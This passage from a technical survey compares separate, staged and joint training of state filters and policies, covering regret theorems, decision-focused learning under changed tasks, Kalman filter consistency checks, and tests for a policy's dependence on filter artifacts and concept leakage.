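If an unsold loaf costs the bakery 1 and a missing loaf costs it 9, the bakery should bake the 90th percentile of demand. For normal demand with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, that is 125.6 loaves. But the bakery's model fixes the standard deviation at 10 and fits only the mean.

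With plenty of data, estimate-then-optimise finds the correct mean of 100 but recommends 112.8 loaves, which is too few. The integrated method learns an incorrect mean of 112.8, and the optimiser adds 12.8 to reach the right number, 125.6. The inflated mean is the kind of artifact that joint training can introduce into a filter, and it works as long as the costs stay the same. If unsold and missing loaves later cost 5 each, the best decision is to bake the median demand, which is 100.

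| Method | Daily regret, costs of 1 and 9 | Daily regret, costs of 5 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate-then-optimise | 9.3 | 0 |
| Integrated | 0 | 15.8 |

### Correct models and wrong models

Elmachtoub and colleagues prove in 2023 that if the model family is well-specified, meaning that it contains the true distribution, the regret of all three methods goes to zero as the data grow. To compare how fast it shrinks, they multiply the regret by the sample size n and compare the distributions that this scaled regret converges to. In the limit, the probability that the scaled regret exceeds any given threshold is no higher for estimate-then-optimise than for the integrated method, and no higher for the integrated method than for sample average approximation. This ordering, called first-order stochastic dominance, covers the whole distribution and not only the average.

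Near the best decision, regret grows with the square of the error in θ. When the model is correct, maximum likelihood has the smallest possible error in large samples, by the Cramér–Rao bound. The integrated method learns about θ only through the costs of decisions, so it uses the data less efficiently and tends to have higher regret.

In the bakery, suppose the model has the correct standard deviation of 20 and there are 100 days of data. Estimate-then-optimise uses the sample mean, which has a standard error of 2 loaves. The integrated method in effect uses the 90th percentile of the sample, which depends mostly on the few busiest days, and its standard error is about 3.4 loaves. The expected regret is about 0.18 for the former and 0.51 for the latter. (With one parameter and one decision, the integrated method and sample average approximation give the same answer here.)

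If the family does not contain the truth, the order reverses. As data grows, the regret of sample average approximation still goes to zero, but the regret of the other two methods generally does not. The remaining regret is never larger for the integrated method than for estimate-then-optimise, because the integrated method picks the parameter in the family that gives the best decision, while estimate-then-optimise uses maximum likelihood to pick the one that fits best.

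Elmachtoub and colleagues extend these results to problems with known constraints and to decisions that depend on observed features. The comparison for correct models also assumes smooth costs, a unique best parameter and no more parameters than decision variables. A neural filter with millions of weights doesn't satisfy these conditions, so the theorems describe only a tendency for such a filter.

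### Slightly wrong models

Real models are rarely exactly right, and the results from 2023 have an awkward gap there. With unlimited data, even a tiny misspecification is enough to reverse the ranking. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, therefore break the regret into parts that shrink at different rates:

estimate-then-optimise: κ₁ + A/√n + B₁/n

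integrated: κ₂ + B₂/n

Here κ₁ and κ₂ are the regrets that remain with unlimited data, and κ₁ is never smaller than κ₂. A is a random term with mean zero, so it makes the regret of estimate-then-optimise more variable. The integrated method has no such term because its target parameter minimises the expected cost within the family, and small errors around a minimum barely raise that cost.

Elmachtoub and colleagues call the integrated method's advantage in the two leading terms a "universal double benefit". Estimate-then-optimise can still have a smaller last term when the model is nearly correct. If κ₁ and κ₂ are also almost equal, estimate-then-optimise may produce very large regrets less often. But a smaller last term doesn't guarantee a smaller total, because even a slight disadvantage in κ outweighs it once n is large enough.

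If the bakery model's standard deviation is wrong by d loaves, the number baked under estimate-then-optimise is off by about 1.28d on average, but its sampling error is smaller than the integrated method's. With 100 days of data, estimate-then-optimise has the lower expected regret as long as d is below about 2.2. With 10,000 days, d must be below about 0.22. More data therefore favours the integrated method, unless the model improves as well.

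Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, analyse this transition in general. They let the distance between the truth and the model shrink as 1/n^α, where n is the sample size, while the sampling error shrinks as 1/√n. This is a mathematical device for keeping both kinds of error in the analysis, and it does not mean that reality changes with the sample size.

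| Model error compared with sampling error | Lowest bias | Lowest variance | Lowest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller (α above 1/2) | All negligible | Estimate-then-optimise | Estimate-then-optimise |
| Similar (α equal to 1/2) | Sample average approximation | Estimate-then-optimise | Depends on the problem |
| Larger (α below 1/2) | Sample average approximation | All negligible | Sample average approximation |

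The integrated method ranks between the other two in every ordering the theorems establish. In the middle row, its moderate bias and moderate variance can give it the lowest total. Lan and colleagues found this in simulations of a shop that stocks several products. Their model assumed normal demand with a variance of 1 and tied all the means to a single parameter, and they distorted the true demand in two ways. The integrated method had the lowest regret when model error and sampling error were similar. Estimate-then-optimise had the lowest regret when the distortion was mild, and sample average approximation did when it was severe.

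The kind of error matters as well as its size. If the true distribution differs from the model in much the same way as a change in the model's parameters would, maximum likelihood corrects for most of the difference by adjusting those parameters. Lan and colleagues give the example of a normal distribution with a slight tilt, which is no longer normal but is close to a normal distribution with a different mean. The resulting bias in the decision is negligible compared with the sampling error. So an engineer who knows that a filter's model is wrong still has to check whether the error affects the actions.

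All of these results measure regret on the distribution that produced the training data. In the two-door example, they would favour the method that uses the lighting. They also assume independent observations, but the observations of a robot that acts on its surroundings aren't independent.

### When the task changes after training

*Decision-focused learning* is another name for training a predictor on the quality of the decisions that an optimiser makes from its predictions. Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, derive what such training leaves out. Let c be the true costs and ĉ the predicted ones. If the optimiser's objective is curved and small changes in ĉ don't alter which constraints bind, the gradient of the regret is

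∇R = P_H (ĉ − c)

The gradient of the squared prediction error is ĉ − c, up to a constant factor. The matrix P_H rescales this error by the curvature of the objective and removes every part that cannot change the decision under the current constraints.

Suppose an investor splits a fixed sum between two equally risky and uncorrelated assets, and a model overestimates their returns by 3 points and 1 point. The shared overestimate of 2 points raises both estimates equally, so it doesn't affect the split. P_H removes it and leaves errors of +1 and −1, up to scale. Squared-error training would correct the shared error too. If the investor can later keep some of the money in cash, the shared error starts to matter, and decision-focused training won't have reduced it.

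Lee and colleagues used this formula in a training method called PEAR, which they compared with other methods under changed constraints. In their shortest-path task, a linear model predicted the costs of 40 edges in a grid from five features, and an optimiser chose the lowest-cost route between two opposite corners. For the changed task, they generated costs the same way but switched to the other pair of corners, so the new routes crossed the old ones. The true costs were a polynomial of the features, so the linear model was nearly adequate at degree 2 but badly misspecified at degree 8.

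The table gives regret as a percentage of the lowest possible cost, averaged over five runs. Every method listed below squared error trains for decision quality, using either a substitute for the regret or an approximation of its gradient.

| Training method | Degree 2, same corners | Degree 2, new corners | Degree 8, same corners | Degree 8, new corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.14 | 0.14 | 15.4 | 14.0 |
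| SPO+ | 0.12 | 9.4 | 4.4 | 43.4 |
| PFYL | 0.18 | 9.4 | 5.2 | 32.3 |
| DBB | 0.51 | 3.6 | 14.8 | 31.1 |
| LAVA | 0.10 | 16.8 | 6.2 | 123.4 |
| PEAR | 0.10 | 0.3 | 4.2 | 21.4 |

At degree 8 with the same corners, most decision-trained models had about a third of the regret of squared-error training, as the theory for misspecified models predicts. With new corners, all of them did worse than squared error, and LAVA's routes cost more than twice as much as the best ones. The degree 2 results are more troubling for joint training because there was little to gain. SPO+ reduced regret from 0.14% to 0.12% on the training task, but its regret on the new task was 9.4%.

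Lee and colleagues suggest that the other decision-focused methods memorise good paths instead of learning costs that transfer. This can happen because every training route through the grid has eight steps, and each step uses exactly one edge from a fixed group. Adding the same amount to the cost of every edge in a group raises the total cost of every training route equally, so the error doesn't affect a loss based on decisions. Routes between the other two corners differ in how many edges they use from each group, so the same error can change which route appears to have the lowest cost.

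Prediction errors at degree 2 fit this explanation. The mean squared error was 0.01 for PEAR, 0.10 for DBB, 0.31 for SPO+ and 1.16 for LAVA, and these four methods ranked in the same order on the new corners. PFYL is the exception because it had the largest error, 1.78, but the same regret as SPO+. PEAR also adds back a small part of the error that P_H removes when the costs are linear. This may have helped it on the new corners, but Lee and colleagues tested different sizes of that part only on unchanged tasks.

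The knapsack task gave a different result. The model predicted the values of 100 items, and an optimiser packed the most valuable set that fitted a weight limit. In training, the limit was half the items' total weight. These are the regrets in percent at degree 8.

| Training method | Limit 0.3 | Limit 0.5 (training) | Limit 0.7 | Limit 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 4.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
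| SPO+ | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| PFYL | 2.7 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| DBB | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| LAVA | 7.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 5.4 |
| PEAR | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Squared error was already the worst method at the training limit, so the change in limit does not fully explain its poor results elsewhere. It was worse than most decision-trained models at a limit of 0.3 and worse than all of them at 0.7, but at 0.9 it beat every method except PEAR. Lee and colleagues think the knapsack favours decision-focused training because packing depends on how items rank, not on their exact values. A ranking learned for one limit is still useful for a nearby one. At a limit of 0.9, the task is to choose which of the least attractive items to leave out, and those items had little influence on decisions in training.

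A third task used real share prices. A model predicted returns for companies in the S&P 100 index, and an optimiser built a portfolio that could not bet against any share. Regret was 85.4% for PEAR and 90.8% for the model trained on squared error, though PEAR's results varied by about 7 points between runs. When Lee and colleagues allowed bets against each share of up to 10% of the portfolio, the squared-error model had the lowest regret at 119.9%, compared with 124.1% for PEAR and more than 129% for two other decision-trained models. The gap widened as they allowed larger bets.

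Although these experiments had no filter, learned policy or sequence of actions, they isolate one cause of failure that should carry over to joint training. A task loss leaves errors uncorrected when they don't affect the current task. A filter that several policies will share, or that will be used after the current task, needs a loss that also penalizes those errors. Decision-focused training also took longer. On the shortest-path task, squared-error training took under 10 seconds, while the other methods took about 24 to 139 seconds.

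### Correcting a wrong model with a state loss

If the true state is available as a label, engineers can train a misspecified filter's parameters on the accuracy of its estimates instead of on a task loss. The parameter values that give the most accurate estimates may differ from the physically correct ones.

A Kalman filter tracking an object in one dimension might assume that the object moves at random with a variance of 0.5 per step and that the sensor has a noise variance of 1. These variances give a gain of 0.5. If both are correct but the object also drifts forward by one unit per step, which the model leaves out, the estimate lags behind by one unit on average and the mean squared error is 1.5. A gain of 0.76 reduces the lag and lowers the mean squared error to 0.74, even though the noise variances that would produce this gain are wrong.

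| Drift per step | Squared error, gain 0.50 (true variances) | Squared error, gain 0.76 (trained) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 1, as in training | 1.50 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 4.50 | 1.04 |

The trained gain also does better if the object drifts faster than it did in training, but worse if the drift stops. Whether training on accuracy helps after a shift therefore depends on its direction, as we would expect from the theorem on accuracy and robustness.

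Greenberg, Mannor and Yannay reported this advantage for optimised Kalman filters in 2021 and again in *Optimization or Architecture* (2023). Filters whose noise settings were trained end to end on a state loss, without a policy, beat filters that used the true noise covariances, even under some shifts. Like the bakery's inflated mean, the trained variances are wrong in a way that compensates for another error. But the filter still outputs an estimate of the state, which a new policy can use.

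### When the policy affects the estimate

Separate training can fail even if the estimator and the policy each work well alone. In *Estimator-Coupled Reinforcement Learning for Robust Purely Tactile In-Hand Manipulation*, Röstel, Pitz and colleagues (2023) trained a robot hand to turn objects that it could feel but not see. Many movements that work when the policy knows the object's true position also make that position hard to estimate by touch. A policy and an estimator trained separately therefore performed poorly together. Using the estimator while training the policy made the estimates more reliable and improved performance.

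The separation principle doesn't apply here, because the hand's actions affect the accuracy of the estimate. The result is strong evidence against separate training, but it doesn't show that the filter must be trained on a task loss. A policy that receives the filter's output during training can learn to handle the object in ways that keep the estimate accurate, even if the filter is frozen. But if the policy's new movements differ greatly from the filter's training data, the filter will need more training on those movements, which can use a state loss.

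Gupta and colleagues placed encoders behind a fixed particle filter and found that frozen and fine-tuned encoders performed about equally well once the pretraining objective suited the task. This also suggests that staged training can be enough. The comparison did not test joint training of the filter itself, but it suggests checking whether the policy receives the belief in a usable form before letting the reward change the belief.

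### Adding an action loss to a state loss

A compromise is to keep the state loss and give more weight to the errors that affect actions. *Estimate, Don't Imitate* (2026) does this by gradually adding an action loss to the state loss. An action loss compares the action the policy takes given the estimated state with the correct action. Unlike a task loss, it requires the correct action as a label, such as the action the policy takes given the true state.

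For small errors, such a loss amounts to a weighted state loss. Let e be the error in the estimate and J the matrix of derivatives of the policy's action with respect to the state. The error changes the action by about Je, so the squared action error is

‖Je‖² = eᵀ(JᵀJ)e

The matrix JᵀJ re-weights the state errors by their effect on the action. Suppose a car's steering command is 2 times its sideways position plus 0.1 times its speed. Then J = (2, 0.1), and an error in position counts 400 times as much as an equally large error in speed.

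Some combinations of state errors don't increase the action loss. If the position is too high by 0.1 and the speed too low by 2, their effects on the steering cancel and the action loss is zero. A different policy that used the speed for braking would receive a badly wrong value. Adding a state loss with weight λ changes the matrix to JᵀJ + λI, so the same pair of errors now adds about 4λ to the loss. Any positive λ penalizes every state error.

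Early in training, the policy's derivatives may not reflect which information the finished policy will use, so a filter trained on them could discard useful information. Starting with the state loss alone also avoids this risk, but it would not remove an artifact that lowers both losses in-sample, like the lighting in the two-door example.

### Conditions that favour each scheme

The choice depends on how wrong the filter is, whether state labels exist, and what will change in deployment. When labels are available, staged training is a sensible starting point, and comparing it with joint training then shows how much the task gradient adds. If the task may change, a small in-sample gain is a poor reason to accept joint training, as the shortest-path results at degree 2 show.

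The last column of the table shows whether the evidence includes a test on a changed task, policy or environment, and not only on new data from the training distribution.

| Condition | Scheme it favours | Main evidence | Tested under a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter's model is nearly correct and data are limited | Separate or staged | Regret theorems of Elmachtoub and colleagues and Lan and colleagues | No |
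| The model is clearly wrong in ways that affect actions, and deployment matches training | Joint | Regret theorems of Elmachtoub and colleagues; unchanged tasks of Lee and colleagues | No |
| The model is wrong, but state labels are available | Staged, with end-to-end filter training | Optimised Kalman filters of Greenberg and colleagues | Yes, for some shifts, without a policy |
| The task or its constraints will change | Staged, or joint with a substantial state loss | Shortest paths and portfolios of Lee and colleagues; their knapsack results mostly point the other way | Yes, without a filter |
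| Another policy will use the filter | Staged, with filter data from several policies | Maze experiments of Jonschkowski and colleagues | Yes, with a changed policy |
| The policy's actions affect how well the filter can estimate the state | Staged or joint, not separate | Tactile manipulation by Röstel and colleagues | Yes, on a real hand, for the coupled system |

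## Tests that reveal dependence on an artifact

Even a staged policy can depend on an artifact of its frozen filter, so engineers need to test for this whichever training scheme they use. In-sample return does not reveal the dependence, because a useful artifact raises it. It makes sense to check existing logs first, then change what the policy receives, and finally change the environment, which usually takes the most resources.

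### Hold out whole groups of data

The team sorts its episodes by the policy that generated them, the environment or the period of recording. It then trains the filter and the policy without one group, runs the policy under that group's conditions and computes

gap = return on new episodes from the training groups − return in the held-out group

A random split puts the same buildings and the same policies on both sides of the split, so the gap stays near zero however strong the artifact is. Holding out a policy instead can reveal dependence on that policy's habits, as it did for the LSTM in the maze. Holding out a building can reveal dependence on its lighting, and holding out a period can reveal dependence on the condition of an aging sensor.

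Suppose the two-door data come from ten buildings. The left door is the dim one in nine of them, and the right door is the dim one in the tenth. A policy that follows the filter's variance then succeeds in 82% of episodes, compared with 80% for one that follows the mean, so training still favours the variance. Holding out each building in turn gives a success rate of 90% in nine buildings and 10% in the tenth. The average is again 82%, which looks better than a sound policy's 80%, so the team should look at the worst group as well as the average.

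A small gap is weak evidence against dependence if all the groups share the artifact. If one building in ten has reversed lighting, a random sample of ten buildings will include none with reversed lighting about 35% of the time. The team can also accidentally hide a gap by fitting the filter's noise covariances or output scaling on all the data before splitting it.

A large gap may also arise because the held-out group contains states that the training data never covered, so it does not prove that the policy exploits an artifact. Jonschkowski and colleagues thought this probably explained their particle filter's errors when the policy changed. The remaining tests help distinguish between these explanations.

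### Check the filter's consistency

A filter is consistent if its errors are as large as its covariances indicate. The consistency check uses the innovation ν (the received observation minus the predicted one) and the filter's predicted covariance S for ν. If the true state is available, the check also uses the estimation error e and the filter's reported covariance P for e.

With a correct model, the innovations have mean zero and are white, which means that they do not correlate over time. For one sensor and N readings, the correlation at a lag of ℓ steps is

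r(ℓ) = Σₖ νₖ νₖ₊ℓ / Σₖ νₖ²

About 95% of these values should lie within ±1.96/√N, or roughly ±0.1 for 400 readings. The size of the errors gives two further measures, the normalised innovation squared (NIS) and the normalised estimation error squared (NEES):

NIS = νᵀ S⁻¹ ν

NEES = eᵀ P⁻¹ e

*Time Dependence in Kalman Filter Tuning* (2021) notes that, for a consistent filter, the expected NIS is the number of observed quantities and the expected NEES is the number of state dimensions n. Computing NEES requires the true state, which usually means a simulator or a laboratory with a tracking system. NIS needs only observations, so a robot can compute it during operation. *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (2020) averages NIS over a window of recent steps for use during operation.

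A single NEES value varies too much to be useful, so testers average over M independent runs. If the filter is consistent and its errors are Gaussian, M times the average NEES follows a chi-squared distribution with nM degrees of freedom, where n is the state dimension. For a two-dimensional state and 50 runs, the middle 95% of that distribution lies between 74.2 and 129.6, so the average NEES should lie between about 1.48 and 2.59. With 500 runs, the interval narrows to between 1.83 and 2.18. For a three-dimensional state and only ten runs, *Recursive Distributed Collaborative Aided Inertial Navigation* (2024) gives a wider interval, from 1.68 to 4.7. Each interval applies to one time step, so over 200 steps even a consistent filter will fall outside it about ten times.

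A value below the interval means the filter is underconfident (*Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization*, 2023). A value above it means the filter is overconfident or, in the case of NIS, that its estimates may instead be biased (*Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose Estimation*, 2021). Scaling the covariance by the same factor in opposite directions changes NEES by unequal amounts. In two dimensions, a covariance that is four times too small raises NEES from 2 to 8, while one that is four times too large lowers it only to 0.5. *Time Dependence in Kalman Filter Tuning* therefore uses the absolute logarithm of the ratio to the expected value, which weights both errors equally.

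These checks can find many errors in a filter's model. For example, the filter that tracked a drifting object with a gain of 0.5 left the drift out of its model. Its predictions trail the object by two units, so its innovations average 2 instead of 0 and correlate at about 0.67 at every lag. Its NIS is 3 instead of 1.

A constant sensor error is harder to find. If the object doesn't drift but every reading is two units too high, the estimate also settles two units too high. The predictions then match the readings, so the innovations are white and NIS is exactly 1. NEES is 9 instead of 1, but computing it requires knowing the true state.

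In *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals*, Gurung, Sathananthan and Pokhrel (2026) encountered a similar problem in a simulated system that tracks a drone by the mobile-phone signals it reflects. The filter's average NEES was 23.29, whereas a consistent filter's would have been 4. The range measurements had a bias of about −8 metres and a spread of only 2.3 metres. Because the measurements were consistently wrong by a similar amount, they lowered the filter's reported uncertainty instead of exposing the error. No setting of the measurement noise made the filter consistent. Gurung and colleagues conclude that later decisions should not rely on the filter's reported uncertainty. Those decisions would include the ones made by a policy that receives the variance.

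Even NEES can look right when the covariance is wrong. *Matrix-Valued Measures and Wishart Statistics for Target Tracking Applications* (Forsling, Julier and Hendeby, 2024) gives an example with two state variables. The filter's error variances, 8 and 2, are correct, but it treats the errors as uncorrelated when their true covariance is 1. The average NEES is still 2, the expected value for a correct covariance. But if a policy acts on the sum of the two variables, the relevant error variance is 12, and the filter's covariance implies only 10.

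To find such errors, Forsling and colleagues rescale each estimation error by the reported covariance and put the average products of its components in a matrix. If the filter is consistent and there are many runs, every eigenvalue of this matrix should be close to 1. In the example, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 1.25. Forsling and colleagues also give the range in which the smallest and largest eigenvalues should fall when the number of runs is limited, and they define a similar matrix for innovations.

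A policy can exploit a filter that passes all of these checks, because none of them involves the policy or the right action. Suppose the sensor is noisier near the dim left door, and the filter correctly reports a higher variance there. NEES then has its expected value at both doors, but the policy can still use the variance to tell the doors apart.

Opposite errors can also cancel in an average. In the two-door example, the mean has a squared error of 0.64 whether the variance is high or low. If the filter reports variances of 0.96 and 0.48, NEES is 0.67 when the variance is high and 1.33 when it is low, and the average is exactly 1. Computing NEES separately for each level of the variance would reveal this filter's error, but it would not reveal a policy's dependence on a filter whose variances are correct.

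### Change one channel of the filter's output

To find out whether the policy uses a channel of the estimator's output, a tester replaces that channel with its value from another episode and leaves the others unchanged. The tester then subtracts the return with the replacement from the return with the original output. In the two-door example, shuffling the variance across episodes cuts success from 90% to 50%. Shuffling the mean has no effect, so the policy ignores the mean, even though it is supposed to indicate the door.

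Setting the variance channel to zero is simpler but less reliable. A real filter never outputs zero variance, and a network may respond arbitrarily to an unfamiliar input. Some sound policies divide by the variance to give confident estimates more weight. Zeroing the variance would break such a policy and make it look dependent on an artifact.

Shuffling across all episodes can also raise a false alarm, because it removes legitimate information along with any artifact. A robot that looks for a landmark when its variance is high should do worse if the variance comes from another episode. Resampling only among cases with the same reference posterior is better. The reference posterior is the belief from a trusted filter, which could be a particle filter with very many particles and a model that the designers expect to hold in deployment. According to the reference, the exchanged cases then call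 for the same action, so a large drop in performance suggests that the policy was using something else.

In the two-door example, suppose the reference posterior depends only on which door the original mean indicates. The variance is high in 74% of the episodes in which the mean indicates the left door. If the tester resamples the variance separately within the left-door and right-door episodes, success falls from 90% to 64%. The loss is 26 points instead of 40 because the resampled variance is still correlated with the mean.

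The policy would pass the test if the reference were the exact posterior for the training buildings. That posterior uses the lighting, so two episodes with the same posterior also have the same variance, and resampling between them would change nothing. The tester therefore has to decide beforehand which relations should persist and build the reference only on those.

If two channels carry the same signal and the policy can use either, changing one may have little effect, so the tester should also change channels in pairs or groups. In a filter with memory, the change should apply only to the copy of the estimate that the policy receives, because otherwise it would also alter the filter's later estimates.

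A learned filter may output hundreds of numbers without individual meanings, which makes it hard to choose what to change in a test. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) describes a method that could help. For policies that play Atari games, the method computes a gradient g at each visited state, the direction in which a small change to the image would move the policy away from its preferred action fastest. The average of ggᵀ over many states is a matrix L, whose principal eigenvector is the direction to which the policy is most sensitive overall.

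These policies had no explicit filter, but a tester could do the same calculation on a filter's output and then resample the output's component along that direction. A sound policy should be sensitive to the state estimate, so sensitivity alone is not a fault.

### Swap in another filter

A policy that uses the state estimate as an estimate should work with any filter that is equally accurate and has the same output format. To test this, the tester trains a second filter independently on a state loss, connects it to the unchanged policy and measures how much the return drops. In the two-door example, success falls from 90% to 50% with a replacement filter whose mean is right 80% of the time and whose variance does not depend on the lighting.

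The second filter needs different training data, not just a different random seed. If its data comes from the same buildings, its variance may also rise in dim light, and the policy would still succeed in 90% of episodes. Matching the filters on accuracy in the training buildings creates a similar problem. The filter that encodes the lighting signal in its mean has a squared error of 0.30 there, so an equally accurate replacement would probably use the lighting too. The tester should compare accuracy under several lighting conditions.

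Swapping filters can cause a large loss in performance even if the policy doesn't depend on an artifact. For example, the policy will fail if the second filter reports positions in another coordinate system or with the sign flipped. A simple linear map, fitted on separate data, can correct such differences, but a very flexible map might learn to reproduce the artifact. Filters like that of Ma and colleagues, in which the particle coordinates have no assigned meaning, are especially hard to swap because there may be no common form to convert to.

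Replacing the estimate with the true state avoids having to train a second filter. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* reports the corresponding experiment for concept models. It replaces all the learned concepts with the true ones and computes

loss = accuracy of a new label predictor trained on true concepts − accuracy of the existing label predictor on true concepts

The first term accounts for tasks that the label predictor could not solve even with true concepts. The study selected pairs of models with nearly the same ordinary accuracy. All six models were jointly trained and had concept accuracy above 99%. The table gives label accuracy in percent and the loss in percentage points. λ is the weight of the concept loss.

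| Dataset | Model | Label accuracy | Loss with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic table | Probabilities as concepts, λ = 5 | 99.0 | 0 |
| Synthetic table | Unbounded scores as concepts, λ = 5 | 99.1 | 30.1 |
| Flat shapes | Unbounded scores, λ = 5 | 96.5 | 0 |
| Flat shapes | Unbounded scores, λ = 0.5 | 96.5 | 13.9 |
| 3D shapes | Probabilities, λ = 0.1 | 100 | 0 |
| 3D shapes | Probabilities, λ = 0.01 | 100 | 67.4 |

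*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* concludes that a drop in performance in this test always indicates leakage, while good performance does not rule it out. The first claim is too strong for filters, because a policy trained on uncertain estimates may never have received a variance near zero. Its performance could drop simply because the true state with zero variance is an unfamiliar input.

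One way to avoid this problem is to replace only the mean. In the two-door example, a policy that follows the mean would then succeed in every episode. The policy that follows the variance still succeeds in 90% of episodes, which shows that it does not use the mean.

### Estimate the leakage

Leakage estimators measure how much information about the right action the filter's output contains beyond its stated meaning. They need no new runs of the policy, but they need a reference c for what the output is supposed to contain. For a filter, c should be the reference posterior, because if c were the true state, even an exact belief could show leakage.

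A direct way to estimate the conditional mutual information is to train two classifiers. One predicts the target y from c, and the other predicts y from both c and the filter's output ĉ. The leakage is estimated by how much lower the second classifier's average log loss is on held-out data, in bits if the logarithm is base 2.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, tested this method on planted leakage. They generated synthetic features, used some to produce the true concepts, and mixed others into both the supposed concept estimates and the target. They varied the number of features used for each purpose to create 30 levels of leakage, and tested the estimator at each level on datasets of 500 to 10,000 cases.

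The estimates generally fell as the planted leakage fell, but their quality depended on the classifier. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, tracked the planted levels most reliably. Random forests often gave negative estimates, though true mutual information cannot be negative, and their estimates sometimes hardly changed with the amount of leakage. A neural network with one hidden layer did reasonably well when there was little noise. An estimate near zero may therefore mean only that the classifier was too weak. In a first test on jointly trained models, Makonnen and colleagues also found that leakage fell as the weight of the concept loss rose.

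Decision trees can show where the leakage occurs. Ragkousis and Parbhoo grouped digits with a tree fitted to the true concepts, then let the soft values split those groups. They kept the same minimum group size for both steps, so any gain must come from the soft values.

In the digit group with the most leakage, these splits raised accuracy from 45% to 58% for sequential training and to 81% for joint training. On bird photographs, the true concepts in one group could not separate two species of woodpecker. The model told them apart by whether its predicted probability of a solid breast pattern was above or below 70%. A tester who sees such a rule can judge whether it should hold elsewhere. The merged tree becomes hard to read for large datasets, and a tester would first have to divide a filter's continuous state into ranges.

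Another approach tests whether supposedly irrelevant outputs predict the target. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, sort the k concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first. They then predict the label from the first ℓ concepts, once with learned values and once with true values. Accuracy is the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. With gap(ℓ) as the learned score minus the true score, their leakage score is

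LEAK = Σ max(gap(ℓ), 0) / (kZ)

where the sum runs over ℓ from 1 to k, and Z is one minus the average score with true values. The result lies between 0 and 1.

A standard concept bottleneck model scored 0.18 on rendered shapes, 0.41 on celebrity faces and 0.10 on birds. On the faces, where the label was gender, the concepts "bald" and "big lips" appeared to add most of the leakage. Debole and colleagues note that because the classifiers are linear, the score can be zero even when the concepts contain information in a non-linear form.

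*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* measures information directly. Its concepts-task leakage score for one concept is

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

where I is mutual information and H is entropy. A second score, ICL, makes the same kind of comparison between pairs of concepts. Both scores stayed near zero for hard models, which by the study's definition cannot leak. Both correctly ranked the model pairs in the table above.

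Across eight dataset settings, the correlation between CTL and the loss with true concepts ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. For an older score based on how well each learned concept predicts the others, it ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. Good performance with true concepts does not rule out leakage, so this loss is an imperfect standard for judging either score.

In the two-door example, knowing which door the mean indicates leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the correct door. The variance removes about 0.36 bits, or half, of that uncertainty. This leakage estimate depends on which mean is used to compute c. If joint training has written the lighting signal into the mean and a tester uses the sign of that mean as c, the measured leakage falls to about 0.10 bits, because c already contains the lighting signal. Computing c from an independent filter's original mean gives 0.36 bits again.

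Leakage also measures only the information available to the policy. A policy that follows the original mean may receive the same variance and ignore it. This policy is safe under any lighting, but the leakage is still 0.36 bits. The channel test is needed to show whether the policy uses the information.

### Change the environment on purpose

If joint training has moved the signal into the mean, the channel test no longer isolates it, because shuffling the mean removes both the artifact and the legitimate estimate. A lighting shift is then needed. The table shows success rates in percent for three policies in the two-door example, the last of which receives only the rewritten mean.

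| Test | Follows the original mean | Follows the variance | Follows the rewritten mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| New episodes, training lighting | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| Variance shuffled | 80 | 50 | 90 |
| Mean shuffled | 50 | 90 | 50 |
| Mean replaced with the true door | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Independent filter swapped in | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| Equal lighting | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| Reversed lighting | 80 | 10 | 10 |

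The shuffling and true-door tests give the same pattern of results for the first and last policies. Swapping in the independent filter lowers the last policy's success rate by 10 points, but the new filter's lower in-sample accuracy could explain the drop. Only the change in lighting clearly distinguishes the two policies. Under reversed lighting, the independent filter would raise the last policy's success rate from 10% to 80%, which would show that the fault is in the original filter.

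In a controlled shift, the tester changes one condition by increasing amounts and records the return and the filter's state error. If the return falls but the state error does not rise, this suggests that the policy depends on something other than the estimate. For the policy that follows the variance, equal lighting cuts success by 40 points, while the mean's squared error stays at 0.64. For the rewritten mean, the state error also rises, from 0.30 to 1.18, but it would also rise for a filter that had merely specialised in the training conditions.

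Consistency checks become more useful after a shift. If the filter with the rewritten mean always reports its in-sample error of 0.30 as the variance, its average NEES is 1 in training, 3.9 under equal lighting and 6.9 under reversed lighting.

A tester can also change a filter's settings. Gurung and colleagues' tracker needs an assumed flying height because its measurements can't determine the height. When they set it to 15 metres for a drone flying at 55 metres, the error along one horizontal axis rose from 7.3 to 33.7 metres, although the radar measurements were as accurate as before. If a policy used such a tracker, the larger tracking error should explain about all of the change in its return.

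A regime change tests whether the filter becomes too certain over time. The tester keeps a hidden quantity constant for n observations, then changes it and counts the steps until the estimate recovers. The test needs several values of n, because a single value can show slow adaptation but not how adaptation depends on the length of the history. Mueller and colleagues' hedging test always had 64 days of observations before the change, so it could not show this dependence.

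Suppose the quantity jumps from +1 to −1, and the tester counts the readings until the estimate falls to zero or below. The second estimator in the table starts at zero.

| Observations before the change | Average of all readings | Moves 10% towards each reading |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 100 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7 |

A recovery time that keeps growing with n suggests that the filter treats the quantity as fixed, but it doesn't show that joint training caused this.

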